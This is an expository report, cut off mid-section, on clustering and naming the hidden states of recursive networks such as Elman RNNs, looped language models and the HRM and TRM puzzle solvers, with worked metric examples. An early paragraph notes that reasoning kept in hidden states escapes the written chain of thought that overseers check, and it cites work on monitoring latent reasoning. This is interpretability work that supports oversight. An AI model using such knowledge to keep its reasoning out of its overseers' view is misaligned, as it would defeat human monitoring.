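# Interpreting How Recursive Neural Networks Organise Their Hidden States

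## Recursive networks and the hidden states they carry

A neural network multiplies lists of numbers by stored numbers, called weights, and passes the results through simple nonlinear functions. In a feedforward network, each layer has its own weights, and an input goes through every layer once. A recursive network applies the same weights repeatedly to update an internal vector of numbers, called its hidden state. Each update is an iteration, and the sequence of hidden states produced from a single input is that input's trajectory.

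"Hidden" means only that these numbers are neither the input nor the output. Training adjusts the weights to make the final output correct, but nobody specifies what the hidden states should represent. Because the weights stay fixed while the network runs, any result that one iteration needs from the previous one must be stored in the hidden state. Researchers who want to know how a recursive network solves a task therefore look there first.

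Hidden states matter for oversight because a recursive network can work through intermediate steps in them without writing anything down. Many language models write such steps out as text, a chain of thought that a person or a program can check. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, point out that working in the hidden state instead removes the "most accessible audit trail" of the computation.

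### Four families and their update rules

The simplest case is the recurrent network that Jeffrey Elman described in 1990. It takes in a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its state once per symbol:

hₜ = σ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the vector for the current symbol, hₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous one, W, U and b are the shared weights, and σ is a function that squashes each number into a fixed range. Suppose the input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the task is to report whether the number of 1s so far is even. At the tenth symbol, the network no longer has access to the earlier ones, so the state h₁₀ has to differ between strings with an even number of 1s and strings with an odd number.

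A tree-structured recursive network works on an input that already has a branching structure, such as a parsed sentence. It updates once per node, merging the states of two children, l and r, into a state for their parent:

p = σ(W l + V r + b)

For "very good film", the network might first merge "very" with "good" and then merge the result with "film". It uses the same weights at every node. The states form a tree, so "iteration" here means a step up towards the root.

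Both of these networks receive their input one piece at a time, whereas the other two families have the whole input from the start and their iterations only revise the state.

A looped language model is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, that runs a block of its layers several times before it produces each output token (a word or part of a word). Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion parameters, usually called Huginn. A first group of layers, P, turns the text x into an embedding e. A block R of four layers then repeats r times, and a last group C turns the final state into probabilities p for the next token:

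e = P(x),  s₀ = random noise,  sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁),  p = C(sᵣ)

During training, the number of iterations varied randomly around a mean of 32. At 32 iterations, the model's eight stored layers unfold into an effective depth of 132 layers, because weight sharing makes the length of the computation independent of the number of weights.

Looped language models differ in what their hidden states must hold. The Ouro models, which *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced at 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, run four iterations. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, class Ouro as a "carry" loop, in which the prompt enters once, as the starting state, and afterwards exists only inside the state. Huginn is a "re-read" loop, which receives the prompt again at every iteration. Ouro's state must therefore preserve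 the question along with any progress on it, whereas Huginn's state need not preserve the question.

The meaning of "one iteration" differs between models. Ouro and Huginn run through a whole stack of layers before repeating it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, instead run each layer twice before moving to the next, so a three-layer stack executes in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Their Loopie models have no state that corresponds to the whole stack after one pass, so an analyst cannot compare iteration 1 of Loopie with iteration 1 of Ouro.

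### The puzzle solvers HRM and TRM

The fourth family consists of small networks that solve grid puzzles, and much of the recent work on hidden states concerns two of them. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, a network of 27 million parameters trained on about 1,000 examples per task. The tasks were solving very hard Sudokus, finding shortest paths through 30 × 30 mazes, and solving ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must infer a transformation from a few example grids. In each task, the network takes a grid as input and outputs another, holding one vector for every cell.

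HRM carries two hidden states, a low-level state z_L and a high-level state z_H, and has a separate transformer module for updating each. With x standing for the embedded puzzle, one cycle looks like this:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), several times

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once

Each forward pass consists of a few cycles. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that the HRM experiments used two low-level updates per cycle and two cycles per pass, for a total of six module applications. The output head, a small final layer that turns vectors into digits or colours, takes only z_H as input.

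The network then feeds both states into another forward pass on the same puzzle, up to 16 times. Wang and colleagues call each pass a segment and Jolicoeur-Martineau calls it a supervision step; this report uses "outer step" for both. At every outer step, training compares the output with the correct solution and adjusts the weights. It passes no error signal back to the previous outer step, so the network learns to improve whatever states it receives. Because training rewards a z_H that decodes to the right answer at all 16 outer steps, an analyst who finds the answer in z_H at an early step has found something the objective directly encourages.

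Another small head estimates from z_H whether the network could stop. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, HRM uses this head only to save time in training and runs all 16 outer steps at test time. Every test puzzle therefore yields a trajectory of the same length, which is convenient for analysts.

Wang and colleagues describe the high-level module as doing slow, abstract planning and the low-level one as doing rapid, detailed computation, an analogy with the brain. Those names record what the designers intended. Whether the states divide the work in that way is a separate question, and Jolicoeur-Martineau found the analogy unhelpful enough to drop it. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network f of about 7 million parameters, or 5 million in the version without attention that did best on Sudoku. She renames z_H as y and z_L as z, and the two update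 equations become:

z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

Three such rounds make one outer step, and again there are up to 16 outer steps. The network runs 21 times per outer step, or up to 336 times per puzzle. One network can perform both updates because the sum includes x in only one of them, which distinguishes the two. On Sudoku-Extreme, the benchmark of hard Sudokus introduced with HRM, this single network solved 87.4% of test puzzles. A version of TRM with separate networks for the two updates solved 82.4%, and HRM solved 55.0%.

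The output head reads y but not z. Jolicoeur-Martineau interprets y as the current answer and z as something like a chain of thought. A later section tests this interpretation against the hidden states.

It is unsettled whether recursive networks need two states. When Jolicoeur-Martineau carried only one state between outer steps, accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme fell to 71.9%, and when she split z into six parts it fell to 77.6%. However, Rodrigues and Kang trained a transformer that repeatedly updates a single state, and it slightly outperformed HRM on whole Sudokus. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists several more comparisons that count against the hierarchy and notes that TRM's own ablations favour it. These results need not conflict, since the networks and their training differ. They suggest that an analyst should not assume the two states have different roles just because the architecture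 separates them.

### What the analyst records

To study such a network, a researcher runs it on many inputs and saves the hidden states in a four-dimensional array, indexed by puzzle, iteration, position and dimension. *Resample the Answer* (Illouz, 2026) gives the sizes for the released version of TRM. Each state has 512 dimensions at every position. There is one position for each grid cell and 16 extra positions in front, so a Sudoku, with 81 cells, has 97 positions. If the researcher saves y after each of the 16 outer steps for 1,000 puzzles, the array has the shape 1,000 × 16 × 97 × 512 and holds about 795 million numbers. Saving z as well doubles that number.

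The extra positions correspond to no cell, but TRM's halting head reads its signal from the first of them, so discarding them would lose information the network uses. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (Sapunov, 2026) gives a stronger reason to keep them, based on a single-state network that repeats one block up to 18 times. That network solved about 2.5% of Sudokus without extra memory positions beside the 81 cells, and about 57% with eight of them.

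No clustering method works directly on a four-dimensional array, so the researcher must first decide what counts as one data point. This choice limits what the analysis can find. There are three common options.

- One position. Each data point is the 512-number vector of one cell at one moment. The Sudoku array above then yields about 1.3 million points (leaving out the extra positions), and each can carry a label such as the cell's digit or row. Kamiya, Koyama and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback*, work at this level when they compare the cells of a puzzle with one another.
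- A pooled average. The researcher averages the vectors of all cells, which gives one compact point per puzzle and iteration. The cost is easy to see in Sudoku. Every solved grid contains each digit exactly nine times, so if a cell's vector depended only on its digit, the average would be identical for every solved puzzle. A network could organise its states perfectly by digit and the pooled data would show nothing of it. They could still show how far along the puzzle is.
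- The joint state. Here the researcher strings the vectors of all cells together into one long vector. Nothing gets lost, but a Sudoku state now has 41,472 dimensions, and 1,000 puzzles over 16 outer steps supply only 16,000 points. Labels have to describe whole puzzles too: solved or unsolved, easy or hard.

Pooled states may form no clusters by digit even when states from single cells in the same network form clear ones.

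When the states are sampled matters as much. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) treats a whole forward pass of HRM as one update, which gives a sequence of at most 16 states but doesn't show the exchange between z_L and z_H within a pass. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) decodes both states at the ends of inner cycles within the pass, but describes the decoded grids as observational checks, not causal evidence.

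Finer sampling can create misleading clusters. In TRM, y changes only once in every seven applications of the network, so saving it after each application gives seven identical copies of every value, which a clustering algorithm will place in very tight groups. Decoding can mislead as well. Wang and colleagues visualised HRM's intermediate solutions by taking the two states at a given moment, running the high-level module once more and passing the result to the output head. Their images show what the network would answer if it updated z_H at that point, which is not quite the same as what either state contains. Looped language models raise the same issue. Olszowiec and colleagues sample at the end of the repeated block, where every iteration feeds the same output path. They also cite earlier work on Huginn in which the decoded content varied with the layer inside the loop it came from.

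### Structural variables

Clusters mean little until someone compares them with a known property of the task or the computation, called a structural variable. Some structural variables come with the input, so the network only has to keep them, but it has to work out others.

| Family | One update per | Given in the input | Computed by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elman network | input symbol | current symbol | automaton state, such as even or odd count of 1s |
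| Tree-structured network | node | word at a leaf, depth of a node | whether a phrase is positive or negative |
| HRM and TRM | application of the network | clue digits, row and column, maze walls | digits of blank cells, broken rules, cells on the path |
| Looped language model | pass through the block | current token and its position | next token, intermediate result of a sum |

An automaton, in the first row, is an abstract machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them at each symbol. Iteration number describes the computation rather than the puzzle, so it belongs in neither column, yet hidden states can differ more by iteration number than by anything else.

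A match between hidden states and a variable is more informative when the network has to compute the variable than when the input provides it. TRM adds the embedded puzzle x to every update of z, so it is already likely that z carries information about the input. If the vectors in z group by clue digit or by the position of maze walls, that only confirms this. Grouping by the digits of blank cells is more informative because the input doesn't contain those digits. In HRM, Rodrigues and Kang found that simple classifiers could recover clue status and wall positions from the earliest states, while variables that depend on the solution, such as rule violations in Sudoku or the validity of a maze path, became easier to recover over the iterations.

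The same variable can be given in some positions and computed in others, as a Sudoku digit is given in clue cells and computed in blank ones. The Sudoku-Extreme puzzles that Sapunov used have 17 to 24 clues, which fill between a fifth and a third of the cells. A clustering of all 81 cells could therefore match the digits partly because of the clues. Kamiya and colleagues avoid this by plotting only blank cells. Olszowiec and colleagues similarly separate prompt tokens from answer tokens in language models.

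"Digit" can also mean either the digit in the correct solution or the one the network would currently output, and early in a trajectory these often differ. Kamiya and colleagues colour their plots by the predicted digit. Because the output head computes that prediction from the hidden state, some agreement between the prediction and the hidden state is inevitable and does not show that the network has solved anything.

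A variable can be "computed" and still be easy to work out. Filling in a blank cell in a row with eight clues takes one step of elimination, whereas Wang and colleagues report that a good conventional solver needs 22 guesses on an average Sudoku-Extreme puzzle. A useful control is to run the same clustering on the embedded input x, before any iteration. If the groups match the variable just as well there, the iterations did not produce the match.

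## How hidden states are clustered and how clusters get their names

A clustering algorithm sorts vectors into groups whose members lie close together. It is not given the word, digit or iteration that each vector came from, so researchers use it to look for structure they did not build into the analysis. The groups still depend a good deal on the researchers' choices about which states to collect, whether to centre and scale them, whether to reduce the number of dimensions, how to measure distance, which algorithm to run and how many groups to accept. Researchers then check whether the groups are stable and decide what to call them.

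### A first case: Elman's word trees

In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) used a program to generate 10,000 short sentences, such as "woman smash plate", from 29 words in thirteen classes. Each word was represented by a vector with a single 1 in a different position, so nothing in the inputs marked "cat" as similar to "mouse". The sentences were joined without breaks into a stream of more than 27,000 words. A network with 150 hidden units learned to predict the next word over six passes through this stream.

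Elman then froze the weights, ran the stream through once more and saved the hidden state after every word. He averaged the states for each word, which gave 29 vectors, and clustered these by repeatedly joining the closest groups. This produced a tree, or dendrogram, in which words with similar average states join low down. Verbs formed one large branch and nouns another. The verb branch divided according to whether a verb takes an object. The noun branch divided into animate and inanimate things, and the animate branch divided further into humans and animals.

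Averaging hidden states can make a network seem to have learned word classes when it has not, a risk that Elman credits to Tony Plate in a footnote. The hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same class follow similar words, so the average state for "man" will be close to the average for "woman". This could happen even in a network that has learned nothing. Elman therefore clustered all the individual states as well. Every state fell in the branch of its own word, and the upper part of the tree stayed the same. This shows that the averages did not hide disorder among the individual states, but an untrained network might well pass the same test, because every occurrence of a word feeds the same input vector into the state. Repeating the analysis on a network with random weights would be a more direct control.

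In another experiment, Elman replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", whose input vector the network had never received. Without further training, zog took the place in the tree that "man" had held. In Elman's interpretation, the network used what it had already learned about word order. It had learned nothing about zog itself, so zog's position must come from the words around it.

Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated Elman's study and got a worse tree, with nouns and verbs poorly separated. They then averaged the hidden states by the word the network had to predict, instead of the word it had just received, and changed nothing else. The grammatical classes came out much more clearly. Clustering the change each word caused in the hidden state worked about as well. Finally, without using the network, they calculated from the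 text how often each word follows each other word. Clustering those frequencies gave a tree very similar to the one from the averaged states. Elman's categories are real, but they are already present in the statistics of the sentences. The tree shows that the network learned those statistics, but it isn't evidence of grammatical knowledge beyond them.

### Preparing the states

In a puzzle solver, the vector for cell i of puzzle p at iteration t mixes several influences. A simple way to write this is:

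h(p, i, t) = m + aₜ + cᵢ + r(p, i, t)

Here m is the average of all states, aₜ is a shift common to every state at iteration t, and cᵢ is a shift common to cell i in every puzzle. The remainder r includes whatever is specific to the puzzle, such as the digit in that cell. Subtracting the average state of each iteration removes m and aₜ, while subtracting the average state of each position removes m and cᵢ.

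Centring hidden states by iteration can change which ones are clustered together. Suppose there are two digits, 4 and 7, and two iterations, and each state has only two numbers. At the first iteration, the state for 4 is (0, 0) and the state for 7 is (0, 1). At the second, they are (10, 0) and (10, 1). An algorithm set to find two clusters will group these states by iteration. Subtracting each iteration's mean turns both states for 4 into (0, −0.5) and both states for 7 into (0, 0.5), so the same algorithm now groups them by digit.

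Both results describe the network correctly. Iteration number accounts for most of the distance between states before centring, and digit organises what is left afterwards. Reporting only one of these results can mislead readers. Centring can also remove differences that a researcher wants to study. If nearly all puzzles are unsolved at the first iteration and solved at the last, subtracting each iteration's average removes much of the difference between unsolved and solved states. Similarly, centring by position helps an analyst find digits but prevents them from finding rows and columns.

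Hidden states can also be scaled before clustering. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation stops a few widely varying dimensions from dominating the distances, but it also gives the same weight to dimensions that barely vary and may hold only noise. Normalising each vector to the same length instead keeps only its direction, so states that point the same way become identical. If a network's vectors grow longer as it progresses on a puzzle, this step removes that information.

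The order of centring and normalising also matters in practice, because hidden states often share a large common component. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, so normalising them first makes them nearly identical. Centring them first turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. This also affects the choice of distance, because cosine distance ignores length and so has much the same effect as normalising, whereas Euclidean distance takes length into account.

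Many analysts also reduce the number of dimensions, partly because distances between random points become nearly equal in high-dimensional space. Principal component analysis, which a later section explains, keeps the directions along which the states vary most, so it discards a variable that lies along a direction of small variation. Another popular method, t-SNE, plots the points in a plane so that close neighbours stay close. It distorts the gaps between groups and can split a continuous spread of points into separate groups, so a t-SNE plot is poor evidence that clusters exist.

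Some reduction methods use extra information, which can influence the clusters. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, analysed internal vectors from ordinary language models, one per sentence of written reasoning. They first trained an encoder to place consecutive sentences close together, so long runs of sentences in one cluster might come from the encoder instead of the language model. To test this, they retrained the encoder on pairs of non-adjacent sentences. The differences they had found between reasoning models and their base models remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

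### What the algorithms do

**K-means** divides the states into k clusters, where k is a number the researcher chooses. It places k centres among the states, assigns every state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. It always returns k clusters, even when the states form a single cloud with no gaps. The border between two neighbouring clusters runs halfway between their centres, so k-means suits round groups of similar width and cuts long or curved ones into pieces. Because the result depends on where the centres start, analysts usually run it several times and keep the solution whose states lie closest to their centres.

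Elman's trees were built with **agglomerative clustering**, which starts with every state as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains. The rule for deciding which clusters are closest is called the linkage. Single linkage uses the distance between the two nearest members, so it can follow a long, thin group but can also join two groups through a few stray points. Complete linkage uses the distance between the two farthest members and produces compact groups. Average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs of members across the two clusters, and Ward's linkage merges the two clusters that add least to the spread within clusters.

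The number of clusters depends on the height at which the researcher cuts the tree. A cut near the top of Elman's tree separates nouns from verbs, and a lower one separates the 29 individual words. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland found similar nesting in a network trained on strings from a small artificial grammar. States for the same point in the grammar formed a cluster, which divided further according to the letters that had led there. The main advantage of a tree is that it keeps all these levels. A drawback is that the standard method compares every pair of states. The 1.3 million cell states from 1,000 Sudokus make about 840 billion pairs, so in practice analysts cluster a sample.

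**DBSCAN** groups states that lie in crowded regions. The researcher sets a radius, ε, and a minimum number of neighbours. Any state with at least that many others within ε is a core point. The algorithm links core points that lie within ε of one another, adds the other states within ε of a core point, and labels the rest as noise. The groups can have any shape. Their number depends mostly on ε, and the same radius applies to the whole dataset. If states are scattered at early iterations and tightly packed at late ones, a radius that separates the late groups will treat many early states as noise. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) also used OPTICS, a relative of DBSCAN that depends less on the choice of radius, in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*.

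**HDBSCAN** drops DBSCAN's single radius. It measures the density around each state by the distance to that state's m-th nearest neighbour. It then raises the distance between any two states to at least the larger of their two neighbour distances, which moves isolated states further from the rest, and builds a single-linkage tree from the new distances. Going down this tree is like running DBSCAN with a smaller and smaller radius. The algorithm accepts a split in a branch only if both sides hold a minimum number of states; otherwise it treats the small side as stray points that have left the branch. The final clusters are the branches that retain the most states over the widest range of densities. The minimum cluster size has the most influence on the number of clusters.

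**Mean shift** starts a marker at each state, moves it to the average of all states within a fixed distance (the bandwidth), and repeats until the marker stops. Each move takes the marker towards a more crowded region. States whose markers stop at the same place form a cluster, so a wider bandwidth usually gives fewer clusters.

| Algorithm | Shape of cluster it suits | What decides the number | Leaves states out? |
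|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | round, of similar width | k, which the researcher sets | no |
| Agglomerative | long or compact, depending on linkage | height of the cut | no |
| DBSCAN | any shape, similar density | radius ε and minimum neighbours | yes |
| HDBSCAN | any shape, varying density | minimum cluster size | yes |
| Mean shift | one dense peak each | bandwidth | usually no |

### How many clusters, and whether they mean anything

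Every algorithm in the table needs a setting that affects the number of clusters, and the right setting can't always be worked out from the task. Even a network that performs its task perfectly may have more clusters than the task has states. Muškardin and colleagues set the weights of an Elman network by hand so that it carried out a known automaton, and the hidden states formed one dense cluster for each combination of automaton state and input symbol. The automaton for deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s has two states and two input symbols, so this construction gives four clusters. If an analyst sets k-means to find two clusters, it might group the hidden states by whether the last symbol was 0 or 1 instead of by whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

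The silhouette score is a common guide. For each state, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means the state lies far closer to its own cluster than to any other, and a negative value means it lies closer to another. Researchers compare different numbers of clusters by averaging the score over all states. Compact clusters score higher, so a correct but elongated cluster can score badly. The score also requires at least two clusters, so it cannot be used to show that the data have none.

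In the example with the digits 4 and 7, grouping by iteration scores 0.90 before centring, and grouping by digit scores −0.45. After centring by iteration, grouping by digit scores a perfect 1. The score measures separation in the space the analyst has prepared, so a high score may reflect only the expected difference between iterations 1 and 2.

Harrasse and colleagues chose the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a statistical model's fit to the data and penalises each extra parameter. This avoids picking a number by eye, but the number of clusters still varies. For the reasoning version of one 14-billion-parameter model, the effective number in use was 5.80, with a standard deviation of 1.86 across datasets and random seeds.

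Resampling tests whether a clustering depends on the particular sample. The analyst clusters many random subsets of the states and checks how often two states that share a cluster in one subset also share one in another. With a recursive network, the subsets should leave out whole puzzles, because states from successive iterations on the same puzzle are often nearly identical, and separating them makes the clustering look more stable than it is. Rerunning k-means with new starting centres is a weaker test, since the data stay the same. Retraining the network from new random weights is a stronger test that shows whether the clusters come from the task or are specific to one network.

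Stability still does not prove that the states form separate groups. If they fill an evenly spread, elongated cloud, k-means with k = 2 will cut it across the middle nearly every time. This can be tested by clustering artificial data with the same average and overall spread as the real states but no clusters. If the real states do not have a higher silhouette score than the artificial data, the algorithm has probably divided a continuum.

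Harrasse and colleagues also used a control to test their claim that the clusters are phases that persist over several sentences. They shuffled the order of the sentences and repeated the analysis. Persistence fell sharply, and the clusters now predicted the next vector worse than a simple linear model did. This is good evidence that the clusters depend on sentence order, but it doesn't show what each phase is for.

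### Four ways to name a cluster

**Running a known automaton in step.** Muškardin and colleagues start the network and a known automaton together, feed both the same symbols and record the pair of states after each one. For the string 1, 0, 1, the even-or-odd automaton goes from even to odd, stays at odd and returns to even. Each hidden state is labelled with the automaton's state at that step, and each cluster takes the label that most of its members carry. This is the most trustworthy of the four methods because the labels exist before anyone looks at the clusters. However, it needs a known automaton, and the network may be doing the task in a different way. The labels odd and even would not explain why there are four clusters instead of two.

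A conventional solver can play the same role for puzzles. It supplies the correct digit for every blank cell of a Sudoku, and those digits are reliable labels. Labels for the intermediate steps are much less reliable, because two solvers can fill in the same cells in different orders, and a network that revises all 81 cells at once need not follow either. A label such as "cell solved at step 12" therefore describes the solver and may not describe the network.

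One way to name a cluster is to read the examples nearest its centre, which works for any data that people can inspect. But these examples are the most typical, so a name that suits them may not fit members near the edge. The reader may also base the name on something that all the examples share but that is also found in other clusters. Reading random members of the cluster and examples from neighbouring clusters helps with both problems.

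Elman called one group of nouns in his tree "large animals", a reasonable name that goes beyond the evidence. Words such as "dragon" belonged to a class that his program placed before verbs like "chase" and "smash". The network received no information about size, and "attackers" would fit just as well. Elman himself notes that the network does not know what its categories contain.

To compare clusters with **independent annotations**, people or a program label the states without seeing the clusters, and the analyst measures how well the labels and clusters agree, using the metrics in the next section. This guards against fitting the name to the group, but it can find only properties that somebody thought to annotate. Each match is also weaker evidence when more properties are tried, because an analyst who compares five clusters with forty properties should expect a few good matches by chance.

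A language model can read hundreds of examples from each cluster and propose a name and a description. It can also write a plausible description of a random collection, so a plausible name isn't evidence that the cluster has a common theme. If another language model judges the names, it may make the same mistakes as the first. Naming and scoring random groups in the same way would show how high meaningless names can score.

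### Naming the steps of written reasoning

In several studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers named clusters of reasoning steps in ordinary language models. These models are not recursive in depth, since each layer runs once per token. The researchers clustered vectors from successive steps in a text, not from repeated passes through the same layers, so their results are not direct evidence about HRM, TRM or looped models. The studies do show how researchers name clusters after seeing them, although naming is easier when each step has text to read than in a network that doesn't write out its intermediate steps.

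In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) divided the answers of three language models into steps, summarised each step with 64 numbers and used k-means to group the steps into five clusters. They read the steps in each cluster and named it by hand. For questions about social situations, the names were "scenario description", "problem framing", "detailed option evaluation", "option analysis" and "answer synthesis".

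The way the 64 numbers are computed suggests a simpler explanation for the clusters. For each step, the researchers multiply the matrix of token vectors by its own transpose, which gives a Gram matrix. They add this to the total from all earlier steps and take the 64 largest eigenvalues, which measure how much the token vectors spread along their main directions. None of these eigenvalues can shrink as the answer goes on, because adding another Gram matrix never lowers them. K-means could therefore produce five neat clusters just by sorting steps according to how much text came before them.

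The average positions that Yu and colleagues report fit this explanation. For their Llama model, with the clusters in order from earliest to latest, the average step numbers are:

| Task | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations (SocialIQA) | 1.16 | 1.58 | 2.14 | 3.09 | 6.47 |
| Common-sense questions (CSQA) | 1.18 | 1.65 | 2.07 | 3.06 | 6.46 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.17 | 1.56 | 2.06 | 3.15 | 6.50 |

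Yu and colleagues take similar patterns across tasks as a sign that the method captures general phases of reasoning. But it would be surprising if arithmetic and questions about social behaviour divided into phases at almost exactly the same steps. This match would be expected if the clusters followed the amount of accumulated text. Centring the hidden states by step number, or clustering only steps with the same number, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

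The labels "answer synthesis" and "detailed option evaluation" seem to have been swapped. The description beside the first is about aligning each option with the context, and the description beside the second is about drawing a clear conclusion. Yu and colleagues check the names against the average position of each cluster, and "answer synthesis" comes third of five, before "scenario description". The mismatch had no consequences because the procedure didn't require anyone to predict anything from the names.

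Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning*, are more careful about what their cluster names mean. Their system describes each sentence of reasoning with four numbers, which measure how concentrated the model's internal activity is, how far it has moved since the last step, how steady its direction is and how uncertain the model is about the next token. A small controller uses these numbers to decide which earlier sentences to keep in view and when to stop. The researchers clustered these states and named the groups "exploit-dense", "explore-dense", "early-anchor" and "sparse-retrieval". They state that they chose the names only after clustering, and that their evidence is the controller's measured behaviour in each cluster, not the names.

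It is right to emphasise this evidence, but part of it is almost automatic. The controller computes its decision to stop directly from the same four numbers, through a single linear layer, so groups of states with different average values will usually have different stopping probabilities as well. This would happen even if the states formed one continuous cloud and the analyst drew the dividing lines arbitrarily. The stopping profiles show how the controller behaves in each region, but they do not show that the regions are naturally separate.

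Other studies use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each vector by combining a few directions from a longer list. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) used one to find directions that match reflection and backtracking without specifying these behaviours beforehand. The method also separated long responses from short ones. An analyst who expected only types of reasoning could easily have mislabelled those two groups as types of reasoning.

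### Testing a name on unseen members

A name chosen by looking at a cluster's states cannot be fairly tested on those same states. People are good at finding a theme in almost any collection, and they drop names that do not fit the examples in front of them, so the name they keep always fits. A better test is whether the name can be used to predict which new states belong to the cluster.

Among studies of written reasoning, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) come closest to this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They trained sparse autoencoders with only 5 to 50 directions on vectors averaged over each sentence, and treated each direction as a category. For each category, a language model read the 100 sentences that activated it most strongly and 100 random members, then wrote a title and description. A language model then used only the title and description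 to sort individual sentences into members and non-members. The sorting was scored by F1, which combines the share of selected sentences that belong to the category with the share of members that were selected. A name vague enough to fit every sentence scores poorly because it lets in too many non-members.

They also retrained one autoencoder with five different random seeds, and on average 93.3% of its categories had a close match between runs. For the same model, 14 of 15 category names matched a label that a person had written. These results make it unlikely that the categories come from a lucky seed or that the names are a language model's invention. However, only the autoencoder was retrained, not the language model under study.

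For a recursive network, an analyst could cluster the states from 1,000 Sudokus and use 500 of the puzzles to choose names. Suppose one cluster gets the name "blank cells that will hold a 7". A program can list the cells that fit this name in the other 500 puzzles without access to the hidden states. The analyst then assigns the states from those puzzles to the existing clusters and compares the two lists. F1 is a better score than raw accuracy for this comparison because, if the cluster holds 5% of all states, a rule that labels every state a non-member is right 95% of the time.

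The test should also include less interesting names, such as "states from the first two iterations" or "cells in the top row". If one of these predicts cluster membership as well as the interesting name does, the clusters are no reason to prefer the interesting one.

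## How to measure whether clusters match a structural variable

An F1 score evaluates one named cluster at a time. An agreement metric measures how well a whole clustering follows a structural variable, such as digit or iteration number, by comparing each state's cluster with its label and giving a single number. Common metrics can give very different scores for the same clusters, mostly because they treat extra clusters differently.

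### Eight states and two clusterings

Every agreement metric starts from a contingency table, which counts how many states with each label fall into each cluster. Suppose two cells of a puzzle hold a 4 and two hold a 7, and an analyst saves each cell's state at iterations 1 and 2. This gives eight states, two for each combination of digit and iteration.

One algorithm might return two clusters that separate the iterations. Another might return four clusters, one for each combination. The counts for each digit are:

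| Digit | Two clusters: iteration 1 | Two clusters: iteration 2 | Four clusters: first | second | third | fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the formulas below, n is the total number of states, n(k) is the number in cluster k, n(c) is the number with label c, and n(c, k) is the number with label c in cluster k.

### Purity and ambiguity

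Purity is the share of states that carry the most common label in their cluster:

purity = (1/n) Σₖ max over c of n(c, k)

The two clusters score (2 + 2)/8 = 0.5 against digit, the lowest possible purity when two labels are equally common. The four clusters score (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/8 = 1 against digit.

Purity ignores everything outside the majority. A cluster of six 4s and four 7s has a purity of 0.6, and so does a cluster of six 4s with one each of 1, 2, 3 and 5, although the second is more mixed. Entropy, which measures how uncertain a label is, picks up the difference. Muškardin and colleagues use it to define the ambiguity of a cluster:

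amb(k) = − Σ_c p(c|k) log p(c|k), where p(c|k) = n(c, k)/n(k)

The base of the logarithm is the number of labels, so ambiguity runs from 0, when all states in the cluster share a label, to 1, when the labels are evenly mixed. Each of the two clusters is half 4s and half 7s, so its ambiguity is −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1. Each of the four clusters has an ambiguity of 0.

To score a whole clustering, an analyst can take a plain average over clusters or weight each cluster by its size, and the results can differ widely. Suppose a pure cluster scores 0 and an evenly mixed one scores 1. If one cluster holds 900 evenly mixed states and nine others hold 10 pure states each, the plain average is 0.1 and the weighted average is 0.91. The weighted average is safer to report because a few small pure clusters cannot offset a large mixed one.

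*V-Measure* (Rosenberg and Hirschberg, 2007) includes the weighted version in its review of older metrics, under the name "Entropy". The paper points out that both purity and this entropy tend to improve as the number of clusters grows, until every state has its own cluster. Eight clusters of one state each would have a purity of 1 and an ambiguity of 0, the same scores as the four clusters, even though no states had been grouped together.

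### Homogeneity, completeness and mutual information

Rosenberg and Hirschberg's remedy is to score two properties. A clustering is homogeneous if each cluster contains only one label, and complete if all states with the same label are in the same cluster. Let H(C) be the entropy of the labels, H(K) the entropy of the clusters, H(C|K) the uncertainty about the label that remains once the cluster is known, and H(K|C) the reverse. Then:

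homogeneity = 1 − H(C|K)/H(C)

completeness = 1 − H(K|C)/H(K)

V-measure = 2 × homogeneity × completeness / (homogeneity + completeness)

The two digits are equally common, so H(C) = 1 bit. Knowing which of the two iteration clusters a state belongs to does not reduce the uncertainty about its digit, so homogeneity is 1 − 1/1 = 0. Completeness is also 0.

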